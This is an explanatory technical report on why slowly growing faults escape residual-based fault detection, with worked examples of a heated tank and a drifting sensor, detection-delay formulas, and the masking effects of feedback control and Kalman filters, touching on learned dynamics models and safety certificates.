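# Slow faults that look like model error: why gradual degradation escapes residual checks, and what follows for learned dynamics models

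## What is an incipient fault, and why can it look like ordinary model error?

Fault detection is the part of control engineering concerned with noticing that a machine has begun to go wrong, preferably before it stops or does damage. The oldest method is a limit check, which sounds an alarm when a measured quantity, such as temperature or pressure, leaves a fixed range. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, says that such checks are simple and reliable but react only after a large change, caused by either a big sudden fault or a gradual one that has been growing for a long time. In model-based fault detection, a computer runs a mathematical model alongside the real machine, gives it the same inputs, and compares the two outputs. This can reveal deviations far too small for a fixed limit to catch. How small depends on how good the model is, which is why slowly growing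 faults are hard to catch.

### A heated tank and its residual

Take a tank of water with an electric heater and a thermometer. The heater puts in P watts. The tank loses h watts to the room for every degree by which it is warmer than the room. When gain and loss balance, the water temperature is

room temperature + P / h

With a 2,000-watt heater, a heat loss of 50 watts per degree above room temperature and a room at 20 °C, a simple model predicts that the water settles at 20 + 2,000/50 = 60 °C. A fuller model would also track the temperature as it approaches 60 °C, but the steady state is enough here. The residual is the thermometer's reading minus the model's prediction, so a reading of 60.2 °C gives a residual of 0.2 °C. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a residual more generally as a fault indicator based on a deviation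 between measurements and computations from model equations.

*A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) states that "in practical cases a residual is never zero", and this is true even of a healthy tank. The thermometer is noisy, draughts change the heat loss from hour to hour, and the measured value of h is not exact. The steady-state formula also leaves out the dip and recovery in temperature when somebody draws off hot water and cold water replaces it. All of these except the noise are model uncertainty, which is the mismatch between a healthy system and its model. Engineers usually state it as a bound on the size of the mismatch.

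Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini (2008), in *Isolation of Process and Sensor Faults*, write the situation down in a form that makes the trouble easy to see:

- nominal model: ẋ = Ax + γ(y, u)
- healthy system: ẋ = Ax + γ(y, u) + η(x, u, t)
- system with a fault: ẋ = Ax + γ(y, u) + η(x, u, t) + β(t − T)·φ(y, u)

Here x is the state (for the tank, its temperature), ẋ its rate of change, u the input and y the measured output. A and γ are the known physics, η is the model uncertainty, φ is the effect of the fault, and β describes how the fault develops after it begins at time T. The uncertainty and fault terms are added together, so the measurements reflect only the effect of their sum. Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini assume that η is unknown but never exceeds a known bound. Under this assumption, any deviation too large for the bound to explain must come from a fault.

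### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold is the largest residual that still counts as normal, and there are roughly two ways to set it.

One way to set the threshold is to add up the worst cases. Suppose the tank's owner knows h to within 2%, which moves the 40-degree rise above room temperature by about 0.8 °C either way. If the thermometer noise stays within 0.2 °C, the threshold has to be 1.0 °C. *A Robust Fault Detection and Isolation Scheme* (Ferrari, Parisini and Polycarpou, 2008) does a more careful version of this sum for three connected water tanks. It lets the simulated tanks differ from the model by 7% in the tanks' cross-section, 10% in the pipes' cross-section and 15% in the outflow coefficients, and adds bounded measurement noise. As long as the assumed bounds hold, its threshold guarantees that there are no false alarms before a fault occurs, but the paper acknowledges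 that faults smaller than the uncertainty can stay hidden. A fault may even have to reach twice the threshold before it is detected. If the healthy heated tank runs 0.8 °C cooler than predicted and the noise takes off another 0.2 °C, the residual starts at −1.0 °C, and a sensor error has to reach 2.0 °C before the residual passes +1.0 °C. The paper's condition for guaranteed detection contains the same factor of two.

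The other way to set the threshold is statistical. The designer picks a tolerable rate of false alarms, records the residual while the machine is healthy, and puts the threshold where healthy residuals cross it no more often than that. *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection* (2022) frames the design problem as making faults as detectable as possible, given data from fault-free operation and a user's upper limit on false alarms. A common choice of threshold is three standard deviations of the residual. If the noise is Gaussian, a healthy reading falls outside that band 0.27% of the time, which at one independent reading a minute is about four false alarms a day. Operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong that often, so the threshold is raised.

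The threshold need not be constant. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) describes thresholds for heading and speed that combine a fixed part with a part that grows when the rover's input changes quickly. This is sensible because models are often least accurate during rapid changes, and it leaves a narrower band for steady driving. The fixed part still has to cover any constant error in the model.

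### Three kinds of fault, and the shape of a slow one

Isermann sorts faults by their behaviour over time. An abrupt fault is a step, such as a wire that breaks. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a loose contact. An incipient fault starts near zero and drifts. Carl, Tantawy and colleagues (2012), in *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Fault Profiles Using Generalized Likelihood Ratio Tests*, give each an equation for the residual r at sample number n after onset, with w for the noise:

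- abrupt: r[n] = A + w[n]
- intermittent: r[n] = A·Z[n] + w[n], where Z switches between 0 and 1 at random times
- incipient: r[n] = B·n + w[n]

A is the size of the jump. B is the fault's growth between samples, which is its drift rate times the sampling interval. An abrupt fault has its full size in the first sample, whereas an incipient one contributes almost nothing while B·n is small compared with the noise. Carl and colleagues tried a detector on recordings from a spacecraft power testbed at NASA's Ames Research Center. It identified 29 of 37 abrupt faults and 25 of 35 intermittent ones, but only 19 of 37 incipient ones. Part of that gap is mislabeling, because the detector detected most of the other incipient faults but reported them as abrupt. A version with an extra test for ramps identified 34 of the 37. Even so, Carl and colleagues call incipient faults the most challenging to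 detect quickly, because the slope is so small compared with the noise.

A ramp cannot go on for ever, and a common formula lets it level off. Chowdhury and Jiang, in *A New Technique for Fast Detection of Progressive Faults*, use

f(t) = f0 · (1 − exp(−k(t − T))) for t after the onset T, and zero before it

where f0 is the size that the fault finally approaches and k is a small constant that sets the pace. The curve is what one gets when a constant push enlarges the fault while some opposing effect grows in proportion to it: df/dt = k·f0 − k·f. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Sliding Mode Observer Based Incipient Sensor Fault Detection*, who study sensors in the traction systems of Chinese high-speed trains, start from a more general equation of the same family.

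For small x, 1 − exp(−x) equals x − x²/2 plus still smaller terms, so the fault is at first close to a straight ramp, k·f0·(t − T). Suppose the tank's thermometer has a fault with f0 = 2 °C and k = 0.001 per day, giving an initial slope of 0.002 °C per day. After 100 days the ramp gives 0.200 °C and the exact formula 0.190 °C, about a fifth of the 1.0 °C threshold. The difference becomes large only much later; after 1,000 days the ramp gives 2.00 °C and the exact formula 1.26 °C. If k is very large, the curve becomes a step, so an abrupt fault is the limiting case of the same formula.

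This also helps in interpreting published detection times. Ferrari and colleagues simulate a growing leak in one of their three tanks and detect it after about 1.5 seconds. At the growth rate they chose, the leak had by then reached about half its final size, and its final opening was twenty times the cross-section of the connecting pipes. The leak counts as incipient by the formula, but its detection time doesn't indicate how quickly the method would detect a fault that develops over months.

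Engineers distinguish faults from failures. In IFAC's vocabulary, a fault is an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition, and a failure is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. The tank with a thermometer 0.2 °C off has a fault but still heats water. Chowdhury and Jiang say a fault becomes a failure at the time t* when f reaches a limit M and afterwards stays at or above it. If f0 is smaller than M, that never happens. Early detection aims to raise the alarm before t*, but a cautious threshold can delay the alarm until after t*. In Chowdhury and Jiang's simulation of a Boeing 747's elevator control, a slow fault starts at 4 seconds and counts as a failure from 10 seconds, but with the threshold high enough to suppress most false alarms, the alarm comes at 11 seconds.

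The word "unpermitted" is somewhat awkward, because a deviation still within tolerance is arguably permitted, so on a strict reading an incipient fault is not a fault in its first weeks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues deal with this by naming stages, from incipient fault to fault to failure, and setting the boundaries from experience or damage statistics. It seems simpler to date the fault from T, as the growth formula does, and to treat its severity separately.

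### What wear, creep and fouling do to the residual

Wear is the loss of material from surfaces that slide on each other. According to Duensing and colleagues, heavy wear of hydraulic parts causes most failures in electro-hydrostatic actuators, which move aircraft control surfaces using their own small pump. In the pump, pistons slide in a cylinder block. As wear widens the gaps between them, more oil leaks back past the pistons and each turn delivers a little less. The control surface still follows its commands, but slightly more slowly than the model predicts. The residual is therefore largest when the actuator works hard and close to zero when the load is light. Isermann calls such faults multiplicative because they multiply another signal.

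Sensor bias creep is usually additive in Isermann's terms, meaning that the sensor's output equals the true value plus a growing offset. In a resistance thermometer, for instance, contamination and mechanical strain slowly change the metal's resistance, and the electronics that convert resistance into degrees also age. The residual shifts by the size of the offset regardless of the tank's operating load.

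Fouling is the build-up of deposits on a surface that transfers heat. If a coil of hot water heated the tank in place of the electric element, limescale would insulate the coil. Less heat would get through, and the water would settle below the predicted temperature, by more at high heat flow than at low. Thermopedia, an encyclopedia of heat transfer, describes three idealised curves for the thickness of the deposit over time: a straight line, a line that flattens, and a curve that levels off at a limit. It calls the last the usual form and adds that fouling often begins slowly, then speeds up before levelling off. The exponential formula instead grows fastest at the start, so for many heat exchangers it makes early detection look easier than it is. Chowdhury and Jiang offer the formula only as an illustration, and it would also not fit a part that wears faster as it gets looser.

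### Two causes, one number

Suppose the tank's thermometer has slowly drifted until it overstates the 40-degree difference from room temperature by 0.5%. In a second, healthy tank, the thermometer is accurate, but the true heat loss is 0.5% lower than the model's 50 watts per degree.

| | True water temperature | Thermometer reading | Model prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 0.5% high | 60.0 °C | 60.2 °C | 60.0 °C | 0.2 °C |
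| Heat loss is 0.5% below the model's value | 60.2 °C | 60.2 °C | 60.0 °C | 0.2 °C |

The operator should recalibrate the sensor in one case and correct the model or do nothing in the other, but no processing of that 0.2 can show which case it is. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe an "inseparable mixture" of incipient fault and modelling uncertainty. Most abrupt faults don't pose this problem because they are large. For example, a 5 °C jump in a thermometer reading is far larger than anything a 2% error in h could produce.

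Whether more data helps depends on the type of sensor error. If the error is a fixed offset, halving the heater power leaves the sensor's residual at 0.2 °C but reduces the residual from the wrong heat loss to 0.1 °C, so the two tanks can be told apart. If the error is a percentage, both residuals halve and the tanks still can't be told apart in steady running. A slowly changing residual doesn't by itself indicate a fault, because draughts vary with the seasons and a healthy tank's residual also changes over months.

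### Models fitted to data

The tank's model came from physics. For many machines, nobody can write down such a formula, so engineers fit a model to recorded data instead. A learned dynamics model is fitted to predict the next state from the current state and action: x(t+1) ≈ F(x(t), u(t)), where F might be a neural network. In *Development of a Residual-Based Anomaly Detection System with Persistence Logic*, Mendoza, Puertas and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for the diesel generators of a Colombian Navy training ship. They fit regression models to the crew's hourly handwritten readings to predict temperatures under given operating conditions, then monitor the residuals. They had few records of real faults to test against, so they simulated them. Their models predict expected temperatures rather than the next state after an action, but the residual works the same way and the same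 difficulty arises. With any fitted model, the error also depends on which conditions the data covered.

Such models matter for safety because controllers act on their predictions. Suppose the water must never exceed 65 °C, and a controller uses a learned model that is off by at most 0.5 °C per step. The controller can then allow any action whose predicted temperature is 64.5 °C or lower, and the real temperature will stay within the limit. A safety certificate, which is a proof that a controller keeps a system within safe limits, depends on an error bound like this one, and people generally estimate the bound from data collected before the controller is deployed. If the heater or the insulation then changes a little every week, the true error can grow past 0.5 °C while the controller still allows predicted temperatures up to 64.5 °C.

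## How long can a slow fault stay below the threshold?

A residual threshold has to leave room for both noise and model error, but the two delay the detection of a slow fault in very different ways. Suppose a fault grows linearly at drift rate s, so that its size after time T is sT. The two formulas below give the delay before the alarm, one for noise alone and one for model error alone. Both were derived for this report. A published theorem agrees with the noise formula, and published detectability conditions contain the same factor of two as the model-error formula.

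The worked example is an imaginary sensor that gives one reading a day and drifts by 0.1% of its range (the span of values it can measure) each month. Its noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5% of range, and the model that predicts its readings is accurate to within Δ = 1% of range.

### If there is only noise

Suppose the model is perfect and stays fixed. The healthy residual is then pure noise, which the calculation takes to be white and Gaussian, meaning that it averages zero and that each day's error is independent of every other day's. One reading reveals almost nothing about a small drift, but the evidence from many readings adds up. The usual measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is with the fault than without it. When a fault of size f shifts the residual, each reading adds f²/(2σ²) on average. On day i the ramp has size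 s·i, so the expected total after T days is

(s²/2σ²) · (1² + 2² + … + T²) ≈ s²T³/(6σ²)

because the sum of the first T squares is roughly T³/3. If the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches a level h, the delay is about

T = (6hσ²/s²)^(1/3)

For the sensor, s is 0.0033% a day. With h = 5, the bracket is 675,000 and its cube root is 88 days. By then the drift has reached 0.29%, just over half the standard deviation of the noise, so nobody looking at individual readings would notice it.

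The level h sets the rate of false alarms. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, prove that for a detector of this type, a level of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. A level of 5 therefore guarantees an average of only about 148 readings, or five months, which would be a nuisance in a plant with hundreds of sensors. To guarantee an average of ten years, h must be 8.2, which lengthens the delay only from 88 to about 103 days because the delay grows with the cube root of h.

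The same theorem paper also supports the cube-root formula. Cao and colleagues study many sensors, an unknown few of which begin to drift at unknown rates, and their detector estimates each slope from the data. For a single sensor, their approximate upper limit on the delay reduces to the cube-root formula. Not knowing the slope is still a disadvantage, because a detector that fits slopes also finds some in pure noise and so needs a higher h for the same false-alarm rate. In one of their simulations, 10 of 100 sensors drift, and drift rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09 per reading give average delays of about 54, 26 and 13 readings. Each tripling divides the delay by about 2.06, close to the 2.08 that the formula predicts.

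Cao and colleagues advise against subtracting each reading from the next to turn the ramp into a small constant shift, because the subtraction doubles the variance of the noise and can make a weak signal disappear altogether. In the extreme case of the imaginary sensor, the drift would become a shift of 0.0033% in noise of 0.71%, and a detector that treated the differences as independent readings would need about 450,000 days to reach h = 5.

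### Compared with a sudden jump

For a step fault the classical result is simpler. As Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) set it out in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, the delay is approximately the evidence level divided by the information in each reading. For a jump of size f in Gaussian noise, that gives

T = 2hσ²/f²

A 2% jump in the sensor supplies more than enough evidence for an alarm in a single reading. A jump of 0.29%, the size the ramp had reached at its alarm, takes 29 days, whereas the ramp took 88. A ramp always takes three times as long as a jump to its final size, because it is well below that size for most of the time. Half of this ramp's evidence came in its last 18 days.

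Faster sampling also shortens the detection delay more for a jump than for a ramp. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which a detector finds a step a tenth as large as the noise after 60 readings, which take two months at one reading a day and one second at 60 readings a second. (The 60 comes from one simulated record; with h = 5 the formula gives an average of 1,000.) A ramp, however, grows with elapsed time, so the first extra readings arrive while the fault is still very small. Taking ten readings a day instead of one would shorten the ramp's delay by a factor of 10^(1/3), from 88 days to 41, provided the noise is still independent between readings.

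Liang and colleagues treat both cases in one theory. They define a growth function g(n), the total evidence expected from n readings after the fault begins. For a low false-alarm rate α, the shortest achievable worst-case delay is close to the n at which g(n) reaches |log α|. g(n) grows like n for a jump and like n³ for a straight ramp. A fault whose effect fades can be much harder to find. If the evidence per reading falls as fast as 1/n, the total grows only like log n, and the theory no longer guarantees good performance. The ramp's cube-root delay therefore depends on the whole drift reaching the residual, which may not happen when a filter or a feedback loop hides part of it.

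### If there is only model error

Now remove the noise and let the model error e take any value between −Δ and +Δ at any time. The residual is sT + e. A threshold that never gives a false alarm has to be at least Δ, since a healthy sensor can produce a residual that large. In the worst case e equals −Δ, and the fault has to carry the residual across the entire band before anything happens:

sT − Δ > Δ, so T > 2Δ/s

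For the sensor, an alarm is certain only after 20 months, by which time the drift is 2% of range. It can come after 10 months if the model error is zero, or almost at once if the error is already at +Δ.

No method can improve on that guarantee if the model error is free to vary. In the worst case, the residual climbs steadily from −1% to +1% over the 20 months. A healthy sensor would produce the same record if its model error rose steadily from −1% to +1% over the same period, so any method that raises an alarm on the faulty sensor would also raise a false alarm on the healthy one. If an engineer knows that the model error is constant, the trend reveals the fault. Often nobody knows this, and a model error that follows the seasons can easily change as fast as the fault. One that swings between −1% and +1% over a year changes by 2% in six months, which is more than three times the sensor's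 drift rate.

| | Noise only, h = 5: delay | Drift at alarm | Model error only: guaranteed delay | Drift at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.1% a month | 88 days | 0.29% | 20 months | 2% |
| Drift of 0.05% a month | 139 days | 0.23% | 40 months | 2% |
| 0.1% a month, ten readings a day | 41 days | 0.14% | 20 months | 2% |

When there is only noise, halving the drift rate increases the detection delay by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. The detector catches the slower fault at a smaller size because it has had longer to average. With model error, halving the drift rate doubles the delay, and the drift at the guaranteed alarm is 2% whatever the drift rate.

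Averaging reduces noise but not systematic error. The mean of 30 readings has 0.09% noise, and the mean of a year's readings has 0.03%. A model error of 1% that affects every reading alike is still 1% in the mean. A quieter sensor or more frequent readings therefore improve only the noise columns of the table.

The operator can't simply install the 88-day detector, because model error also triggers it. Suppose the sensor is healthy but the model is off by a steady 1%. The detector is built to flag anything other than zero-mean noise as a fault, so by the same arithmetic its evidence reaches 5 after about 28 days, about a third of the time it would take to detect the real drift. To prevent such false alarms, the designer has to allow for model error, and the delay then depends on Δ again.

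A jump larger than 2Δ is certain to trigger the alarm at the first reading, but a smaller one can stay hidden for as long as the model error opposes it, possibly forever. A straight ramp eventually triggers the alarm, but real faults often level off. The tank thermometer with the exponential fault curve had a threshold of 1.0 °C. Its fault approaches 2 °C, twice the threshold, without ever exceeding it, so detection is never guaranteed.

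### Why the fault has to be twice the bound

Like Ferrari and colleagues' condition for their water tanks, the guarantee that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fault Detection and Isolation of Uncertain Nonlinear Parabolic PDE Systems* has a factor of two. It covers processes that vary along a length as well as over time, such as a reactor through which heat and chemicals move. They fit a neural network to the unknown healthy dynamics, with an approximation error of at most ξ. The threshold is the largest residual this error can cause, plus a small allowance ϱ for what the simplified model leaves out. The monitor averages the size of the residual over a recent window and compares the average with the threshold. An alarm is certain if the fault's effect on the dynamics stays above 2ξ + 2ϱ for long enough.

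How long a fault has to last depends on its size. With ϱ set to zero, a fault of three times the bound has to last for 57% of the averaging window plus 2.7 times the response time of the estimator that produces the residual. As the fault's size falls toward twice the bound, the required time grows without limit. For a ramp that takes months, the time to reach twice the bound usually makes up nearly all of the delay.

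The proof assumes that measurements are available at every point along the length of the process, that the inputs and states of the process stay bounded and keep returning to similar patterns, and that ξ is a true bound. The fault in the paper starts abruptly, but the argument uses only the fault's size within the window, so it also applies to a ramp. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a smaller fault will also trigger the alarm if the model error pushes in the same direction.

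Zhang, Yuan and colleagues argue that enough neurons can make ξ, and therefore the smallest fault that is sure to cause an alarm, as small as desired. This would be the right fix, since a smaller Δ shortens the delay in direct proportion. But they estimate ξ from errors in the training phase, so it doesn't cover the error added when a healthy machine changes after training, for instance because of the weather. For faults that take years to develop, a short training run seems unlikely to supply a bound that lasts.

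In practice the bound can be very wide. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (Dallabona, Blanke and colleagues, 2023) lists the uncertainties in a model of the hydraulics that turn a wind turbine's blades. Masses and cylinder areas are accurate to 1%, but the stiffness of the oil is uncertain by 40% and the friction coefficients by 80%. The paper's formula for the smallest safely detectable fault multiplies each uncertainty by its greatest effect on the residual, adds the greatest effect of outside disturbances, and divides by the residual's sensitivity to the fault. It has no factor of two because the fault's effect only has to exceed that of the uncertainty. At exactly that size the two effects could still cancel, so an alarm would be possible but not certain.

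Dallabona and colleagues also note that such limits are often too conservative even when the parameter ranges are right. The effect of an uncertain parameter varies with what the machine is doing, so a constant threshold has to allow for the moment when that effect is largest.

### Thresholds that follow the operating point

An adaptive threshold, like the rover's, is meant to reduce that waste by widening the band only where the model is poor. According to *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning*, early designs used fixed thresholds that ignored time and the system's inputs. Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock then introduced adaptive thresholds to deal with model uncertainty, and Clark set thresholds using functions of the inputs that he chose by trial.

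*Distributed Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control of Uncertain Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) shows a common way to construct the threshold. The designer supplies a bound on the model error that depends on the current state, and passes it through a linear filter with the same response time as the estimator. The threshold is the filter's output plus a term for the initial estimation error. The filter is needed because model error takes time to build up in the residual and to fade from it. After a period of large model error, the threshold narrows gradually instead of dropping at once and causing a false alarm.

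How far does this help against a ramp? The heated tank gives a rough answer. At 2,000 watts its threshold was 1.0 °C, of which 0.8 °C covered model error. That error is proportional to the heater power, so at 500 watts it is only 0.2 °C, and with the same 0.2 °C of noise an adaptive threshold can narrow to 0.4 °C. Let the thermometer's offset grow by 0.002 °C a day:

- If the tank always runs at full power, the alarm is certain after 1,000 days.
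- If it regularly runs at 500 watts but keeps the fixed threshold of 1.0 °C, the alarm is certain after 700 days, since less model error opposes the fault.
- If the threshold narrows as well, the figure is 400 days.

This gain comes from the periods at low power. A tank that runs at 2,000 watts all year doesn't benefit, because its adaptive threshold stays at 1.0 °C. The alarm is also still certain only when sT exceeds twice the current threshold, so halving the drift rate doubles the delay from 400 days to 800.

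The result also depends on the type of fault. Suppose the thermometer overstates the temperature rise by a growing percentage instead of a growing offset. The alarm is certain once the error reaches 5% at full power, but at 500 watts the error has to reach 8%, because the fault's effect and the model error both shrink at lower power while the noise stays the same. Pump wear also shows most under heavy load, which is often where the threshold has to be widest.

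More elaborate designs calculate a tighter band. In *Incipient Fault Detection Based on Robust Threshold Generators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2017) note that incipient faults rarely push a residual past thresholds based on disturbance bounds. Their method runs additional estimators alongside the machine to continuously compute the highest and lowest residuals that the permitted disturbances allow. These limits set the threshold, and the design requires the smallest residual under a fault to exceed the largest threshold without one.

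They test it in one simulation of an inverter in a railway traction system. The fault appears at 0.25 seconds, and the alarm follows within the half-second run. But the paper defines an incipient fault by its size relative to the disturbances, which for this inverter is 10 to 20 times as large. Even the smallest such fault is far above the factor of two, so the simulation offers little evidence about a fault that starts near zero and grows for months.

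Ding, Li and Liu (2022), in *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems*, go further and let the threshold depend on the residual itself. They treat the recorded inputs and outputs as a single vector and measure its distance from the set of all records the model could produce. They claim this makes faults significantly easier to detect, and illustrate the methods on a laboratory three-tank system. A better measure of distance can remove unnecessary width from the band. However, any threshold that avoids false alarms has to admit every residual a healthy machine could produce under the current conditions, and if the model error can grow slowly, some of those residuals look exactly like a slow ramp.

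An adaptive threshold can rise as a fault grows. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) uses a detection threshold with one term that depends on the size of the control input, and warns that this can make faults harder to detect. A slow fault could therefore stay below the threshold even if model error does not happen to mask it. For example, as a pump wears, its controller has to drive it harder to get the same flow, so a threshold that rises with the control input also rises with the wear.

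## How do feedback and self-correcting models hide a slow fault?

The delays worked out so far assume that the whole drift reaches the residual, but in many machines it doesn't. A feedback controller adjusts the machine until the sensor reading matches its target, and a self-correcting model adjusts itself until its prediction agrees with the sensor. Both remove small, persistent differences, including those caused by a slow fault.

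### Feedback control

The heated tank has so far run at a fixed power. Now suppose a controller compares the thermometer reading with a setpoint of 60 °C and adjusts the heater power to bring the reading to the setpoint. Most such controllers have integral action, so the power keeps falling while the reading is above the setpoint and keeps rising while it is below. The textbook page *integral reset control* gives the example of a motor-driven valve whose stem keeps moving while a liquid level is off its setpoint. The controller stops adjusting only when the difference is zero, and the training text *Reset (Integral) Control Systems* names this exact return to the setpoint as the main advantage of integral control. But the controller returns the sensor reading to the setpoint, and that reading may differ from the true temperature.

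Suppose the thermometer suddenly starts reading 1.0 °C too high. The controller cuts 25 watts for every degree above the setpoint, then waits for the water to settle before correcting again.

1. The reading is 61.0 °C, so the power drops from 2,000 to 1,975 watts. The water settles at 59.5 °C and the thermometer reads 60.5 °C.
2. The power drops to 1,962.5 watts. The water settles at 59.25 °C and the thermometer reads 60.25 °C.
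3. Each further correction halves what is left of the difference, until the thermometer reads 60.0 °C, the water is at 59.0 °C and the heater runs at 1,950 watts.

With a slow fault, the reading hardly moves. Suppose the error grows by 0.002 °C a day and the controller corrects once a day, each time halving the difference between the reading and the setpoint. The next day's drift adds another 0.002 °C, so the difference levels off at 0.004 °C, while the water cools by 0.7 °C in the first year.

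If a weakening heater delivers 10% less power than the controller commands, the controller raises the command to 2,222 watts. The heater then delivers the 2,000 watts the tank needs, and both the reading and the water stay at 60 °C. The table compares these cases with a healthy tank that loses 2% less heat than the model assumes. The last column shows the residual of a model that receives the commanded power as its input.

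| | Reading | True temperature | Commanded power | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, model exact | 60.0 °C | 60.0 °C | 2,000 W | 0 °C |
| Thermometer reads 1.0 °C high | 60.0 °C | 59.0 °C | 1,950 W | +1.0 °C |
| Heater delivers 10% less than commanded | 60.0 °C | 60.0 °C | 2,222 W | −4.4 °C |
| Healthy, heat loss 2% below the model's value | 60.0 °C | 60.0 °C | 1,960 W | +0.8 °C |

So feedback keeps the fault from showing in the reading, but the fault still shows in the control effort, and a model that accounts for the commanded power still produces a residual. That residual is again ambiguous, because a thermometer that reads 0.8 °C high would also bring the power down to 1,960 watts, and this case can't be distinguished from the healthy tank in the last row by the power alone. A room one degree warmer than usual would lower the power by 50 watts, as much as the 1.0 °C sensor error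 does, so the monitor also needs the room temperature.

A second thermometer can identify the sensor fault, since it would read 59.0 °C in the faulty tank and 60.0 °C in the healthy one. The water in the tank with the weak heater really is at 60 °C, so a thermometer would not help there, but a power meter would show 2,000 watts against a command of 2,222.

Many installations lack the second sensor. Bull (2006), in a pharmaceutical trade article on humidity control, warns that displays, recorders and alarms routinely share a connection with the feedback system, and recommends a separate monitoring system with its own sensor. If a shared thermometer in the tank drifted 5 °C low, the controller would hold the water at 65 °C, the safety limit from the earlier example, while the display and the high-temperature alarm both registered 60 °C. The textbook page *diagnosing feedback control problems*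 similarly assumes that the operator has a manual measurement or an instrument known to be trustworthy to show that the process is off its setpoint. Even then the cause could be anywhere in the loop, since every component affects all the others. *Data-driven sensor fault diagnosis systems for linear feedback control loops* (2017) notes that the loop both spreads an incipient sensor fault to other quantities and makes the fault look as though something had corrected it.

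Feedback can also make a gradual fault look sudden. Suppose the tank's heater can draw at most 2,500 watts and loses 1% of its output each month. For 20 months the controller compensates, and the recorded temperature stays flat. After that the command is at its maximum, and the water cools by 0.5 °C every month. Someone who examined only the temperature would date the start of the fault 20 months too late.

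### A filter that follows the drift

Self-correcting estimators do to the model what feedback control does to the machine. The best known is the Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement, compares the prediction with the measurement that arrives, and moves its estimate part of the way towards it. The difference between measurement and prediction is the innovation, and the fraction by which the filter corrects is its gain, K. When the filter tracks a single quantity that may wander, it simply predicts that the next reading will equal the present estimate:

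innovation = reading − estimate

new estimate = estimate + K · innovation

Now let the sensor drift by s between readings. Ignore the noise for a moment and call today's innovation ν. After the correction, the estimate is still (1 − K)·ν short of today's reading. Tomorrow's reading is higher by s, so

tomorrow's innovation = (1 − K)·ν + s

The innovation stops changing when ν = (1 − K)·ν + s, which gives

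ν = s/K

The innovation stays at s/K however large the drift becomes, because the estimate climbs at the same rate as the reading, a fixed distance behind it. The same arithmetic applies to the heated tank, whose controller had a K of 0.5 and held the reading 0.002/0.5 = 0.004 °C from the setpoint.

Take the imaginary sensor from before, with one reading a day, a drift of 0.1% of range a month and noise of 0.5%, and let a filter with K = 0.05 track it. The innovation rises towards 0.0033/0.05 = 0.067% and stays there. Its noise is slightly larger than the sensor's own, because the estimate is uncertain too; the variance is σ²/(1 − K), which makes the standard deviation 0.51%. A constant shift in noise follows the formula for a jump, so the delay at evidence level 5 is

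T = 2 · 5 · 0.263 / 0.067² ≈ 590 days

if the innovation is at its full size from the start. Its gradual rise adds another month. A detector with a fixed reference needed 88 days. By the time the filter's innovation gives the alarm, the sensor is about 2% of range off, compared with 0.29% for the fixed reference, and the estimate is wrong by nearly as much.

Halving the drift rate now multiplies the detection delay by four instead of 1.6, because the evidence in each reading depends on the square of s/K. The sensor drift of 0.05% a month would take six and a half years to detect.

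A fault that stops growing disappears from the innovation because the estimate catches up. A jump of 0.29%, which took 29 days to detect against a fixed reference, appears in full in the first innovation, but each later innovation is 5% smaller than the last. The expected evidence totals only 1.6, short of the 5 needed. With this filter, a jump must be about 0.5% or more to supply enough evidence, no matter how long the wait.

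Comparing each reading with a rolling baseline, the average of the previous 39 readings, gives the same steady residual of 0.067%, because those readings are on average 20 days old. The result also applies to the rolling baselines used with learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning.

### Why the filter has to adapt

It may seem that the designer should just choose a smaller gain. At K = 0.025 the delay falls to about 200 days, including the initial rise. But in a Kalman filter the gain follows from an assumption about the healthy machine. If the true quantity takes a random step with standard deviation w between readings, the steady gain satisfies

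w² = K²σ²/(1 − K)

For the sensor above, a gain of 0.05 corresponds to a random step of 0.026% a day, almost eight times the daily drift. Over a year, such steps typically move a healthy quantity about 0.5% from its starting value. A detector with a fixed reference would report this movement as a fault within weeks. The designer needs the adaptation to avoid false alarms from harmless changes such as ageing and seasonal variation.

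Putting this expression into the delay formula gives a somewhat surprising result:

T = 2hw²/s²

Apart from the initial rise, the delay depends only on the drift rate and on how much wandering the filter permits, not on the sensor noise. A quieter sensor makes drift easier to detect, but it also raises the filter's gain, so the filter absorbs the drift faster and the two effects cancel. The alarm comes when the drift has reached about three times the distance a healthy quantity would typically wander in the same period.

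Whether the filter wastes evidence therefore depends on whether w is right. If the healthy quantity does wander that much, the innovations contain all the information in the readings, so no other treatment of them would accumulate evidence faster. If it hardly wanders, the filter delays detection by more than 500 days without any benefit. Often nobody knows which is the case, because measuring slow wandering takes years of healthy data.

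A filter that also estimates how fast the quantity is changing can absorb even more of the drift. It learns the slope of a straight ramp, so the innovation falls back towards zero instead of levelling off at s/K. Only an accelerating drift still leaves a constant innovation.

### Slow satellite errors in aircraft navigation

Aircraft navigation is a well-studied example. A GPS receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. An inertial system calculates position from accelerometers and gyroscopes, with very little noise but an error that grows slowly. A Kalman filter combines the two, using GPS to correct the inertial error. If a satellite's clock begins to drift, the measured distance to that satellite drifts too, and the filter can easily treat the change as inertial error.

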